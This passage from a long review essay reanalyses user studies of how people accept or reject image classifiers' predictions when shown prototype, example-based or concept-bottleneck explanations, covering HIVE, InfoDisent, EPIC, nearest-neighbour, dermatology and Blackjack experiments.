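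With heatmaps, Kim and colleagues could use both correct and wrong predictions, and they asked people which class was correct and which class the model had chosen. In the first version of the study, on ImageNet photos with the class names hidden, BagNet users identified the model's choice 56.0 per cent of the time and the correct class 42.0 per cent of the time. For GradCAM users, the figures were 34.6 and 27.8 per cent. So people could learn something about what the model had chosen without learning as much about whether it was right. This did not surprise Kim and colleagues, because the methods were built to show how a model reaches its answer, not to flag the photos on which it is likely to fail.

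### Similarity, understanding and preference

Participants' similarity ratings suggest that they did look at the patches. In the ProtoPNet agreement task, they rated pairs of patches 2.9 out of 4 on average when they accepted the prediction and 2.0 when they rejected it. For ProtoTree, the averages were 2.4 and 2.0. Participants were doing what the designers intended, looking for resemblance and accepting the prediction when they found it. That strategy works only if the patches for wrong species look less alike than the patches for the right one, and apparently they often don't.

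Kim and colleagues also compared people's ratings with the models' own similarity scores. For ProtoTree the correlation was 0.06, so the model's scores were almost no help in predicting how similar a person would find two patches. Their evidence of a gap between people and ProtoPNet is weaker than they imply. They ranked the pairs by the model's score and tested whether human ratings fell from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The correlations were −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task, both in the direction expected if people and the model agreed. Neither was statistically significant, but the reported p-values fit a comparison of just ten points, one for each rank. A test that small could easily miss a real relationship, so the lack of a significant result doesn't establish a gap.

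Participants rated their own understanding of the method at three moments, on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).

| Study | After the introduction | After the task | After seeing their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet agreement | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| ProtoPNet distinction | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| ProtoTree agreement | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| ProtoTree distinction | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Average of all 19 studies | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

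People did not learn how badly they were doing by working through the explanations. They rated their understanding of the method about the same after the task as before it, and lowered their ratings only after seeing their scores. Several wrote that they had expected to do better, and one was surprised that the result was barely higher than random guessing. None reported being surprised by how well they did. The drop was small, though, and people still rated their understanding between "fair" and "good". The walker never gets a score, so she would keep the higher opinion of her own understanding.

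At the end, Kim and colleagues asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to the one they had just used. On average, participants wanted 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for a low-risk use such as identifying birds for education, 8.2 for an automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 for a self-driving car. In the ProtoPNet agreement study, the high-risk average was 9.4 points. An increase of that size, from 79.9 to 89.3 per cent, would nearly halve the mistakes, and the average participant would have kept the model with explanations if the increase were any smaller.

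They said this after learning their scores. One participant said that with an unexplained model "there's no way for me to question or check its progress if it's wrong". Yet people using ProtoTree had just shown that they could hardly check it either. These are also answers to a hypothetical question from people with nothing at stake. Some wanted large gains before they would switch, while others said they would switch for a one-point improvement.

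### The repetitions with InfoDisent and EPIC

Kim and colleagues list their small sample of 50 people per study as a limitation. Two later research groups repeated the agreement task with newer kinds of prototype explanation, each with 60 participants per set of photos.

*InfoDisent* (Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor, 2024) keeps most of a pretrained network and replaces the last stage. The new stage rearranges the network's features so that each channel (one of the network's many feature maps) responds to something recognisable. An explanation shows the channels that mattered most for the prediction, each illustrated by the five training photos that activate it most strongly, with a yellow box around the relevant part.

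*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) presents its explanations in much the same form but doesn't change the predictions. It multiplies the network's features by a matrix that separates the channels, then undoes the multiplication in the final layer, so the prototypes describe a decision that an ordinary network has made.

Both groups recruited people through Clickworker, another site for paid online tasks, and asked them how confident they were that the model was correct or incorrect. The d′ and c columns are again illustrations calculated from the reported averages.

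| Explanation and photos | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoDisent, birds | 80.7% | 57.3% | 0.68 | −0.53 |
| InfoDisent, ImageNet | 60.2% | 44.7% | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| EPIC, birds | 61.1% | 70.6% | −0.26 | −0.41 |
| EPIC, ImageNet | 63.7% | 55.3% | 0.22 | −0.24 |

The bird results for InfoDisent are similar to those for ProtoPNet, though participants accepted somewhat more predictions, both correct and wrong, and were slightly better at telling the two apart. Struski and colleagues concluded that users were "significantly less overconfident than random guessing". Someone guessing at random would accept half of the wrong predictions. The conclusion therefore fits their ImageNet data, where participants accepted 44.7 per cent, the only rate below half in any of these agreement studies, but not their bird data, where participants accepted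 57.3 per cent.

With EPIC on birds, people accepted 70.6 per cent of the wrong predictions and 61.1 per cent of the correct ones. They would have done better by reversing every answer. If the walker used such a system and it was right 80 per cent of the time, the labels she accepted would be right slightly less than 78 per cent of the time, so checking the explanations would leave her worse off than accepting every label. Borycki and colleagues note that users found it hard to identify wrong predictions, as in earlier work, but do not discuss the fact that users accepted wrong predictions more often than correct ones.

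Each participant answered 20 questions. Even if only half of those belonged to this task, and half of those showed wrong predictions, chance would produce a reversal this large less than one time in fifty if the answers were independent. They were not quite independent, because each participant gave several. It is therefore safer to conclude that EPIC did not help people spot wrong bird predictions than that it reliably misleads them. On ImageNet, the difference was in the normal direction.

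Borycki and colleagues also excluded anyone who gave the same answer to every question, and recruited replacements until they had 60 valid responses. This is a normal precaution against people who click through without reading, but it would also have removed anyone who sincerely believed every prediction and ticked "fairly confident that the model is correct" each time. If there were such people, the true acceptance rates were higher than the published ones.

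Both papers print their results next to HIVE's figures for ProtoPNet and GradCAM, but the comparison is weak evidence for ranking the methods. The participants came from different websites, and the studies used different photos and, most importantly, different classifiers. A good classifier gets the easy photos right, so its remaining mistakes tend to be between species that look alike, which are harder for anyone to catch. The repetitions do show that the basic result was not limited to one sample of workers or one display. With four kinds of prototype explanation, people accepted between 54 and 71 per cent of wrong bird predictions.

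### Guessing which class the model chose

Developers of prototype models more often use an easier task with two choices. A participant sees a photo and an explanation for each of the model's two highest-ranked classes, then says which class the model chose. A participant who guesses will be right 50 per cent of the time on average.

Struski and colleagues collected results for birds from earlier papers. Users scored 51.5 per cent with ProtoPNet, a result that chance could explain. They scored 60.0 per cent with PIP-Net, which learns prototypes meant to match what people see as similar, and 62.1 per cent with ProtoConcepts, which illustrates each prototype with several patches instead of one. They scored 67.9 per cent with LucidPPN, which was designed to make prototypes less ambiguous. In Struski and colleagues' own test, users scored 64.7 per cent with InfoDisent. Borycki and colleagues later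 measured 55 per cent for EPIC.

In HIVE, people chose correctly among four species 54.5 per cent of the time. This can be reconciled with ProtoPNet's 51.5 per cent if people can usually rule out the species that the model ranked third and fourth, but have to guess between the top two. They would then be right about 50 per cent of the time in both tasks.

A good score in the two-choice task shows that the explanations for the two classes look different enough for a person to see which class the model chose. ProtoPNet apparently fails at this. Even a good score, though, doesn't show that people can tell whether the model was right. When the model mistakes a Brewer's sparrow for a clay-coloured sparrow, the correct answer in the task is "clay-coloured sparrow", so someone could score 100 per cent and still accept every mistake the model makes. EPIC's users did slightly better than chance at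 naming the model's choice on birds, but worse than chance at judging whether a prediction was correct.

More recent user studies are even further from testing that judgement. In *ProDG* (2026), volunteers picked which of two explanations better matched a photo, but one of the two came from randomly selected classes, which should be much easier to rule out than a close runner-up. Volunteers did clearly better than chance on ImageNet. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) had 120 people match a prototype to one of four regions in a new image. Participants chose the right region 69 per cent of the time with DisParQ and 60 per cent with PIP-Net, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Both studies test whether people can read the explanations. The walker needs to read them, but that won't help her much if they are just as readable when the label is wrong.

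### Objections to HIVE's design

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticised HIVE at some length in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* before running their own experiments on part-prototype models.

They complained that HIVE was small, with only two prototype methods and one set of photos for them. This was fair in 2023, but the repetitions have since added two more methods and ImageNet, and participants still accept wrong predictions at a high rate. Nobody in this line of work has tested bird experts, though Kim and colleagues wondered how experts would do.

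Davoodi and colleagues also object to fine-grained ratings, because people differ in what they mean by "somewhat similar" or "fairly confident". This problem affects the similarity ratings and self-rated understanding. It hardly affects the main result, because Kim and colleagues reduced the four confidence levels to two, so a participant who confuses "somewhat confident" with "confident" is still counted in the same group. But the scale has no midpoint, so undecided participants had to choose a side, and some of the acceptances of wrong ProtoPNet predictions may have come from them.

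Another complaint is that HIVE uses the correct species to measure the quality of prototypes, even though participants had no reason to know the fine distinctions between 200 kinds of bird. The complaint is fair if the aim is to find out whether a prototype is recognisable and resembles the matching patch, because a wrong prediction can come with perfectly clear and similar patches. HIVE's low scores therefore don't prove that the prototypes are bad. But to test whether explanations help people catch mistakes, participants must not already know the birds. Davoodi and colleagues hid the class names in one of their tests to limit the role of prior knowledge.

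Their point about rectangles is harder to answer. ProtoPNet's boxes can cover much more than the area the model responded to. In one of their examples, the model had responded to the background, but the box also included part of the subject. A viewer who sees a bird's wing in both boxes will think the model compared wings. Some of the wrong predictions that HIVE's participants accepted may have looked convincing for this reason, and a more exact outline might have revealed the mistake. Kim and colleagues could reply that ProtoPNet's designers published boxes, so people would meet the same problem in practice. That defends HIVE as a test of ProtoPNet as it stands, but it doesn't show that prototype explanations in general have to fail.

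A related objection is that HIVE assumes every part of an explanation makes sense on its own, when some prototypes show only background. This objection seems less damaging, because participants could give such a pair a low rating and reject the prediction. If a meaningless prototype leaves them unable to judge, the explanation has failed, and HIVE is right to count that as a failure.

Davoodi and colleagues make the most important criticism of HIVE. They say Kim and colleagues departed from how the models work by sorting prototypes by class and hiding the activation values, which are the similarity scores. Sorting by class does little harm, because each ProtoPNet prototype belongs to one species and counts almost entirely in that species' favour. But hiding the scores could matter a great deal, because only the scores distinguish a close match from a poor one. If scores tend to be lower when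 the model is wrong, HIVE removed a clue that might have helped people notice the error.

Kim and colleagues left out the scores for practical reasons. People in the pilot studies could not cope with the full display, and ProtoPNet's scores aren't comparable between photos. They also wanted people's own judgements of similarity, which a printed score would have influenced. The instructions for one version of the agreement task did tell participants that the pairs ran from most to least similar and that the model gave more weight to the top ones, but a ranking cannot show that all ten matches are poor. HIVE's result is therefore about pairs of patches without scores, and it leaves open whether people would accept fewer mistakes if they saw a score they could interpret.

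Davoodi and colleagues did show relative scores, and their participants could then name ProtoPNet's prediction 96 per cent of the time, but this again measures whether people know what the model chose. They accept HIVE's agreement and distinction tasks as adequate for ProtoTree, because those tasks keep the structure of the tree. HIVE's critics therefore dispute its ProtoTree result least, and that result was its worst for prototypes, with almost no discrimination.

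### Why there is no group without explanations

None of the 19 studies included people who saw predictions without any explanation. Such a group would be almost pointless because the species names were hidden. Without the patches, a participant would see only a photo of a bird and the label "Species 90", and would have to guess. Random guessing can therefore replace a control group for measuring people's accuracy. Compared with guessing, ProtoPNet's explanations made people slightly more accurate.

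The 50 per cent chance rate cannot replace a control group without explanations when the question is how willing people are to accept a prediction, because people who see no explanation need not accept half of the predictions. HIVE's data are equally consistent with a higher or a lower rate. People might accept 65 per cent of all predictions without explanations because they assume that computers are usually right about such things. In that case, ProtoPNet's explanations would have lowered acceptance of wrong predictions to 53.6 per cent and raised acceptance of correct ones. Or people might accept only 40 per cent, because a number alone gives them no reason to believe a prediction, and the explanations would then have raised acceptance of wrong predictions by 13.6 points.

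Kim and colleagues nevertheless wrote that explanations "engender human trust", even for incorrect predictions. Their experiments show that people shown an explanation accept many wrong predictions, but not that the same people would have accepted fewer without it. To test that, an experimenter has to make the label something people can judge without the explanation, for instance by showing the species name or reference photos, and then withhold the explanation from some of them, as other researchers have done.

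## Whether the explanation causes the acceptance

People who see prototypes or similar examples accept many wrong predictions, but perhaps they would accept just as many without them. The explanation causes the overreliance only if the same users would accept fewer wrong predictions when shown those predictions alone. With F again as the share of wrong predictions that users accept, the size of the effect is

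effect on overreliance = F with the explanation − F without it

Once the walker has judged a photo with five similar sparrows beside it, she can't judge it again as if she had never seen them, so she can't supply both numbers. Experimenters therefore randomly assign people to see the explanation or not, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance, and compare the groups' averages.

The groups with and without explanations must see the same predictions from the same model, with the same confidence scores and the same background information about each label. This is possible even with ProtoPNet, because the app can hide the patches once it has computed the label. Many experiments lack this control. Some compare people who have an AI's help with people who work alone, which mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the prediction. Others, like HIVE, compare explanations only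 with each other, which can't show whether any of them is worse than no explanation.

### Handwritten digits

In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) ran three studies that separated the effect of examples from the effect of the model's reliability. Participants judged a network's readings of handwritten digits, with or without similar training images next to them, and the network's error rate ranged from 3 to 60 per cent. They rated individual classifications for correctness and reasonableness, and the whole system for trust and satisfaction. The examples affected only how people perceived the errors.

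In two experiments with 349 people, reported in *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) found that seeing examples led people to rate the model's misreadings of digits as more correct.

Unlike the walker, these participants could see the right answer, since nearly every adult can read a 6. Someone who compares a misread 6 with a very similar 1 may think "it's a 6, but I see why it said that" and rate the error as less bad. That person has understood the mistake and would not necessarily act on the wrong label. So this is good evidence that examples change how people judge errors, but weaker evidence that examples make people accept those errors.

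Once the error rate rose above 4 per cent, people trusted the classifier less and saw it as less correct and less reasonable. The examples had no significant effect on trust. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, at least some of this trust was warranted, because it fell when the model got worse. This was possible because participants noticed the mistakes, which the walker can't do.

### Advice about diabetes

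van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, measured whether people followed advice. They tested a system that helps people manage their diabetes, and compared explanations based on rules, explanations based on examples, and no explanation. Both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their performance on the task. Rule-based explanations did give people a slightly better understanding of the system, but this did not lead to better decisions. Because rules were persuasive too, the effect can't depend on anything peculiar to examples.

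### Nearest neighbours and matched patches

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) comes closest to testing prototype explanations. It introduces two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, which compare parts of a new photo with parts of training photos, as ProtoPNet does. Each finds the 50 most similar training photos, re-ranks them by their five best-matching pairs of patches, and returns the most common label among the top 20. The two differ in how they find the matches. The explanation shows up to five training photos of the predicted class, with boxes around the matching patches.

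Other participants saw plain nearest neighbours, or only a label and a confidence score from ResNet-50, an ordinary network. Two more groups saw the photos from the matched-patch explanations without the boxes. About 60 people used each display for birds and about 60 others for ImageNet. Each person judged 30 predictions, drawn from a pool in which half were right. Before each prediction, everyone saw sample photos of the predicted class, six for a bird species and three for an ImageNet class, so even people without an explanation had something to compare the image with.

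Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen report how often each group accepted predictions and how often its judgements were right. When half of the predictions are right, these two figures determine F and H, the share of correct predictions that users accept:

H = acceptance + accuracy − 50

F = acceptance − accuracy + 50

For nearest neighbours on birds, H is 81.53 + 64.75 − 50 = 96.3 per cent and F is 81.53 − 64.75 + 50 = 66.8 per cent. The table gives the results for all six displays, with an illustrative d′ calculated from these averages.

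| Display | Birds: right accepted | Birds: wrong accepted | Birds: d′ | ImageNet: right accepted | ImageNet: wrong accepted | ImageNet: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89.9% | 58.8% | 1.05 | 92.0% | 28.9% | 1.96 |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 66.8% | 1.35 | 95.4% | 43.8% | 1.84 |
| EMD-Corr, photos only | 92.9% | 64.6% | 1.09 | 95.2% | 39.8% | 1.93 |
| EMD-Corr, photos and boxes | 84.9% | 49.7% | 1.04 | 93.8% | 36.1% | 1.89 |
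| CHM-Corr, photos only | 92.7% | 61.2% | 1.17 | 96.5% | 41.4% | 2.03 |
| CHM-Corr, photos and boxes | 86.0% | 46.6% | 1.17 | 94.7% | 40.3% | 1.87 |

On bird images, people shown nearest neighbours accepted more wrong predictions than people given no explanation, and people shown matched patches accepted fewer. On ImageNet, people given no explanation accepted the fewest. The study's abstract presents matched patches as the best tested method for rejecting wrong decisions, which is true only for birds.

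Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen point out that ImageNet consists largely of familiar things. People already know what a cab looks like, so photos of cabs tell them little but can still make a wrong label seem plausible. In one case, both ResNet-50 and EMD-Corr labelled a tow truck as a cab. Everyone who saw only the label rejected it, but three of the six people who also saw photos of cabs accepted it. Testing the causal claim requires a comparison like this, with the same picture and the same wrong label, but this is a single case the researchers picked as an illustration.

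Most of the study isolates the effect of the explanation less well, because each group judged a different classifier's predictions. ResNet-50's mistakes may have been easier to spot than those of the nearest-neighbour classifier. The confidence scores also differed. ResNet-50 showed its softmax probability, while the other classifiers showed the share of the top 20 photos that belonged to the predicted class. The researchers mention an earlier experiment in which all groups judged the same classifier and nearest neighbours helped people compared with no explanation. The neighbours alone therefore may not explain the 15-point rise in wrong acceptances on ImageNet.

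Comparing photos with and without boxes avoids much of this problem because the predictions come from the same classifier. On birds, adding boxes cut the acceptance of wrong predictions by about 15 points for both classifiers and raised accuracy by about four points. But it also cut the acceptance of correct predictions by seven or eight points, and d′ hardly changed. The boxes seem to have made people stricter without making them better at recognising mistakes. Accuracy rose because half of the predictions were wrong and people had been accepting too many.

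Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suspect that people lose confidence in a prediction when some of the boxes mark uninformative background. That would explain the pattern, since a box around a twig makes any label look doubtful, even a correct one.

The nearest-neighbour group has the highest d′ on birds, although it accepted the most wrong predictions. Its members accepted nearly everything, but they distinguished right from wrong labels better than the raw figures suggest. The exact value is uncertain, because the groups judged different classifiers and d′ is sensitive to small changes when H is close to 100 per cent.

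### Examples from rival species

In *PCNN*, Nguyen and colleagues compared the usual five photos of the predicted species with one photo of each of the model's five highest-ranked species. Lay volunteers at their institution, 33 shown the usual display and 27 shown the new one, each judged 30 bird predictions from the same classifier.

| Measure | Five photos of the predicted species | One photo from each of five species |
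|---|---|---|
| All predictions accepted | 85.15% | 64.81% |
| Accuracy of judgements | 54.55% | 64.58% |
| Right predictions accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 77.72% | 50.69% |
| d′ | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| c | −1.05 | −0.43 |

The last two rows are again illustrations calculated from the averages. The ten-point gain in accuracy is slightly inflated because the first group happened to see more wrong predictions (525) than right ones (465). With equal numbers, the gain would be about eight points.

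Most of the change is in c, so people became much less inclined to accept. They may also have become better at spotting mistakes, but if the judgements are treated as independent, chance would produce a difference in d′ this large about one time in twelve. The experiment had no group without examples, so it can't show that photos of a single species are worse than no photos, but it does show that the choice of photos matters a great deal when their number stays the same.

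The reason rival species should help is a matter of probability. By Bayes' rule,

new odds that the label is right = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the label is right ÷ chance of this evidence if it is wrong)

Suppose the walker's app is right 80 per cent of the time, which gives odds of 4 to 1. It shows her a photo of a clay-coloured sparrow that closely resembles her bird. Suppose it can find such a photo for 95 per cent of its correct labels and 90 per cent of its wrong ones, since it tends to confuse species that look alike. The odds rise to 4 × 0.95/0.90 = 4.2, so the impressive-looking match raises the probability that the label is right only from 80 to 81 per cent.

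Now suppose the app also shows her a rival species, Brewer's sparrow, and that the rival looks closer to her bird for 15 per cent of correct labels and 60 per cent of wrong ones. If the rival looks closer, the odds that the label is right fall to 4 × 0.15/0.60 = 1, and she should give it only a 50 per cent chance. If the predicted species looks closer, the odds rise to 4 × 0.85/0.40 = 8.5, or an 89 per cent chance. Both results are informative because the comparison tends to come out differently when the app is wrong.

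The underlying ResNet-50 ranks the correct species first for 85.9 per cent of photos and in the top five for 97.5 per cent, so in about four out of five of its mistakes, the correct species is one of the other four. This share may differ for the re-ranked version of the classifier that the volunteers judged. The volunteers still accepted half of the wrong predictions. Seeing the correct species on the screen doesn't help newcomers much if they can't tell which of two terns matches the photo better.

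### Examples that the model got wrong

An example can also give people a reason to doubt the model's prediction. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they judged either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or which of five professions a biography described. Participants first answered 16 questions without the model. Later they answered the same questions with the model's prediction and an explanation. For eight questions, the explanation was weights or highlights for the features that mattered. For the other eight, it was two similar cases from the training data, each shown with the model's prediction and the true answer.

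The model was right on 62.5 per cent of the questions. With examples, people got about 71 per cent right on both tasks, better than the model and better than the 60 or 61 per cent they got alone. Feature weights did not significantly improve their accuracy. When the model was wrong, people did about as well with examples as they did alone, but worse with feature weights.

That last average combines two opposite results. The table counts the correct answers people gave to the 78 questions that came with examples and that the model got wrong.

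| The model's record on the two similar cases | Right answers alone | Right answers with the prediction and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 15 of 23 (65%) | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| Right on at least one | 23 of 55 (42%) | 14 of 55 (25%) |

When people saw that the model had failed on both similar cases, they nearly always rejected its answer. In all other cases, they did worse than they had alone. This warning never appeared when the model's prediction was right, but it appeared for fewer than a third of the wrong predictions.

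These are small numbers, and the participants were unusual, since 42 per cent considered themselves experts in machine learning. The drop from 42 to 25 per cent is also relative to people who had no AI, so the wrong prediction, not the examples, may have caused it. The difference between the two rows is more informative, because everybody in the last column saw a prediction and two examples. Chen, Liao and colleagues use this difference to explain why an earlier study by Wang and Yin found no benefit from examples. Wang and Yin showed only cases that the model had classified correctly, so participants never got this kind of warning.

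### When examples harm and when they help

There is reasonable support for the claim that explanations cause acceptance when they show only evidence for the prediction. Examples of this kind made misread digits seem more correct and seemed to persuade people to follow wrong advice about diabetes. Nearest neighbours were also associated with more acceptance of wrong labels on both birds and ImageNet, though the classifiers differed in those comparisons. The claim is plausible but untested for ProtoPNet's patches. Matched patches, which are similar but not the same, were associated with fewer wrong acceptances on birds.

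Examples are more likely to help when they can give the user a reason to doubt the prediction, such as examples of a rival species or of similar cases the model got wrong. The user must also be able to interpret them. Comparing two terns takes some skill, but anyone can see that a model got two similar cases wrong. The ImageNet results suggest that examples help less when people already know the task.

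Whether a display looks helpful also depends on how often the model is wrong in the experiment. A display that makes people stricter saves them from some wrong labels but costs them some right ones. If both kinds of mistake count equally, it pays off only when the model's error rate exceeds

extra right predictions rejected ÷ (extra right predictions rejected + extra wrong predictions rejected)

| Change of display, on birds | Extra wrong predictions rejected | Extra right predictions rejected | Error rate needed |
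|---|---|---|---|
| From no explanation to CHM-Corr's matched patches | 12.2 points | 3.9 points | 24% |
| From nearest neighbours to no explanation | 8.0 points | 6.4 points | 44% |
| From one species to five | 27.0 points | 11.2 points | 29% |

In the experiments, about half of the predictions were wrong, so all three changes look like improvements. In ordinary use, these bird classifiers are wrong on 11 to 17 per cent of photos. If people kept accepting and rejecting at the same rates, all three changes would lead to more mistaken judgements overall.

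However, the two kinds of mistake are rarely equally bad. When a model is wrong on 11.4 per cent of photos, as in the *PCNN* study, showing five species is worthwhile if accepting a wrong label is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one. That is doubtful for a walker who wants to name a sparrow, but plausible for a patient choosing a dose of insulin.

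## Reliance on concept bottleneck models in joint decisions

With photos and matched patches, the walker can only accept or reject the label. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) also lets her change a concept that looks wrong and see whether the label changes. Koh and colleagues expected such interventions to help people and models work together more effectively, but they tested only simulated corrections.

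Two research groups have since tested CBMs with people. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, concluded that interventions brought no reliable gain in accuracy and could lead to overtrust. Bogani and colleagues concluded that CBMs can make people more accurate than a label alone does, if the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people use the controls.

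### Clinicians and skin images

Furby and colleagues asked 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology to decide whether each of ten photos showed malignant melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The clinicians saw a CBM's diagnosis and a list of 22 clinical concepts, each with a slider from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Moving a slider updated the diagnosis. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps. The model was right on seven of the ten photos.

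Seven clinicians intervened, in a total of 32 of the 120 decisions. The clinician's diagnosis matched the model's in 81.8 per cent of the 88 decisions without an intervention, and matched the model's initial label in 65.6 per cent of the 32 with one. Accuracy was almost equal, at 78.6 per cent for the clinicians who intervened and 78.0 per cent for the five who never did.

Furby and colleagues treat agreement with the model as a sign of trust. The model was right 70 per cent of the time, so they take 81.8 per cent agreement as evidence of overtrust, and 65.6 per cent agreement as evidence that interventions helped clinicians match their trust to the model's accuracy.

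The clinicians chose when to intervene, and a doctor who disagrees with a label has much more reason to try the sliders than one who agrees with it. Disagreement may therefore have led to the interventions rather than resulted from them. The reported p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-sided test that appears to treat the 120 decisions as independent, although they came from only 12 people.

Clinicians can also agree with the model often without relying on it. If a doctor ignores the model, gets 78 per cent of such photos right, and makes mistakes that are independent of the model's, the two will still agree in 0.78 × 0.70 + 0.22 × 0.30 = 61 per cent of cases. That is not far below the 65.6 per cent agreement in the decisions with interventions, and the clinicians reported giving the model's predictions little weight.

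Furby and colleagues also report that agreement with the model rose by almost 13 points after interventions, to 78.1 per cent. This figure includes any answer that matched a label the model showed, whether before or after an intervention. Because there were only two diagnoses, every answer counted as agreement once the label had flipped. Agreement with the model's final label was 65.6 per cent, the same as with its first.

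### What agreement can prove

Agreement can still prove that people accepted some mistakes. Let a be the share of cases in which the user's answer matches the model's label, and m the share in which the label is right. The matches are made up of right labels she accepted and wrong labels she accepted. She can't have accepted more right labels than there were, so

accepted wrong labels, as a share of all cases ≥ a − m

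If the model is right on seven photos out of ten and a doctor agrees with it on eight, she must have accepted at least one wrong label.

The agreement rate a and the model's accuracy m have to describe the same decisions. Furby and colleagues compare an a from the 88 decisions without interventions with an m from all 120. If the model was also right in 70 per cent of those 88, the clinicians accepted wrong labels in at least 11.8 per cent of them, or about ten decisions. But they may well have intervened more often on the photos that the model got wrong. The model was wrong in 36 of the 120 decisions. If 20 of those 36 were among the 32 with interventions, the model was right in 72 of the other 88, or 81.8 per cent, which equals the agreement rate. The clinicians could then have accepted every right label and rejected every wrong one when they left the sliders alone.

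Taking all 120 decisions together avoids the problem. The model's first label was right in 84 of them, and the clinicians agreed with it in 93, so they accepted at least nine wrong labels.

Their accuracy narrows this down. Call the number of accepted wrong labels y. The clinicians then accepted 93 − y right labels and rejected 84 − (93 − y) = y − 9. In a choice between two diagnoses, every mistake is either an accepted wrong label or a rejected right one, and the clinicians made 26 mistakes. So

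y + (y − 9) = 26, which gives y = 17.5

The half in the result means that one of the published counts is slightly off, but the result must be close. The clinicians accepted about half of the 36 wrong labels and rejected about a tenth of the correct ones. Lay people in HIVE accepted a similar share of ProtoPNet's wrong labels but rejected a much larger share of the correct ones.

This doesn't show that the concepts caused the overreliance. All 12 clinicians saw the concepts and had the sliders. No group saw only the diagnosis or worked alone, so the clinicians might have made the same mistakes anyway.

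### Blackjack

The second experiment had better comparison groups. Furby and colleagues recruited 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play 15 games of Blackjack. Participants played the first game without help. In the other 14, a CBM recommended a move based on a picture of the cards. Its concepts described the cards, for example the total value of the player's hand or the dealer's first card. The researchers scored each move against a standard strategy guide, so a good move counted as correct even if the player lost.

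Eight groups of 13 took part. Four used an accurate model, and four used a weaker one trained on a deck with differently drawn aces and sevens. For each model, one group saw only the recommended move, one also saw the concepts, one could change the concepts with sliders, and one had both sliders and heatmaps.

| Model and display | Agreement with the model | Correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, move only | 79.8% | 84.6% |
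| Accurate model, concepts shown | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| Weaker model, move only | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Weaker model, concepts shown | 73.9% | 81.4% |

Showing the concepts raised both agreement and accuracy. The p-values are 0.036 and 0.042, but the tests were one-sided, and both values would exceed the usual 0.05 threshold in two-sided tests. The result is encouraging for concept explanations but not very secure.

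Of the 52 players who had sliders for intervening on the model's concepts, 23 used them, in a total of 60 moves. Furby and colleagues report that players agreed with the model in 86.7 per cent of those moves, compared with 77.1 per cent of moves without interventions. The higher figure counts a match with any recommendation that appeared during the move. Agreement in the 60 moves was 76.7 per cent before the sliders were used and 83.3 per cent with the final recommendation, so it did rise somewhat. But this rise may not reflect greater reliance on the model, because a player can also reach agreement by adjusting the concepts until the model recommends the move she already wanted.

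Players who intervened were not significantly more accurate than those who didn't. With the weaker model and no heatmaps, players who used the sliders chose 84.3 per cent of moves correctly, compared with 75.7 per cent for those who didn't. With the accurate model, the figures were 83.8 and 86.6 per cent. This is consistent with interventions helping when there are errors to fix, but each figure comes from only part of a group of 13.

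Furby and colleagues conclude that interventions can produce overtrust, because agreement rose but accuracy didn't. This is hard to reconcile with the model's accuracy. When they compare agreement with accuracy, they give the models' task accuracy as 99.8 and 96.4 per cent, but according to their methods section, those are the accuracies of the concept predictions. The recommended moves were right 98.9 per cent of the time for the accurate model and 81.3 per cent for the weaker one.

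The difference hardly matters for the accurate model but matters a lot for the weaker one. Players agreed with the weaker model's initial recommendation 74.3 per cent of the time, which looks like severe distrust when compared with 96.4 per cent but is only seven points below 81.3 per cent. Because a − m is negative in both comparisons, it doesn't prove overreliance, but it doesn't prove good judgement either. Players could have followed all of the weaker model's bad recommendations and rejected a quarter or more of its good ones, and agreement would still have been below the model's accuracy.

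Even the corrected figures may not describe the moves people actually played. Players who saw the accurate model's concepts agreed with it in 84.5 per cent of moves. A player can be right only by following a good recommendation or rejecting a bad one, so if the model was right 98.9 per cent of the time, these players could have been right in at most 84.5 + 1.1 = 85.6 per cent of moves. Furby and colleagues report 91.0 per cent. They averaged agreement over moves and accuracy over players, which may explain part of the gap. The model may also have been less accurate on hands that came up in play than on its test images.

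### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran two larger experiments. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided whether a photo showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow, after seeing three examples of each. The researchers expected people to be fairly familiar with emails but to disagree about concepts such as "operational tone". They expected the sparrows to be unfamiliar, but concepts such as "striped chest" to be easy to see.

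Each participant was in one of four groups. The first had no AI, the second saw only the model's label, the third also saw six concepts as coloured boxes, and the fourth could also click on those boxes to switch concepts on or off. Assignment was random, except that the last 151 recruits for the sparrow study went to the groups that still needed people. Everyone judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. Participants were told in the instructions that the model could make mistakes, but they never learned whether their own answers were right.

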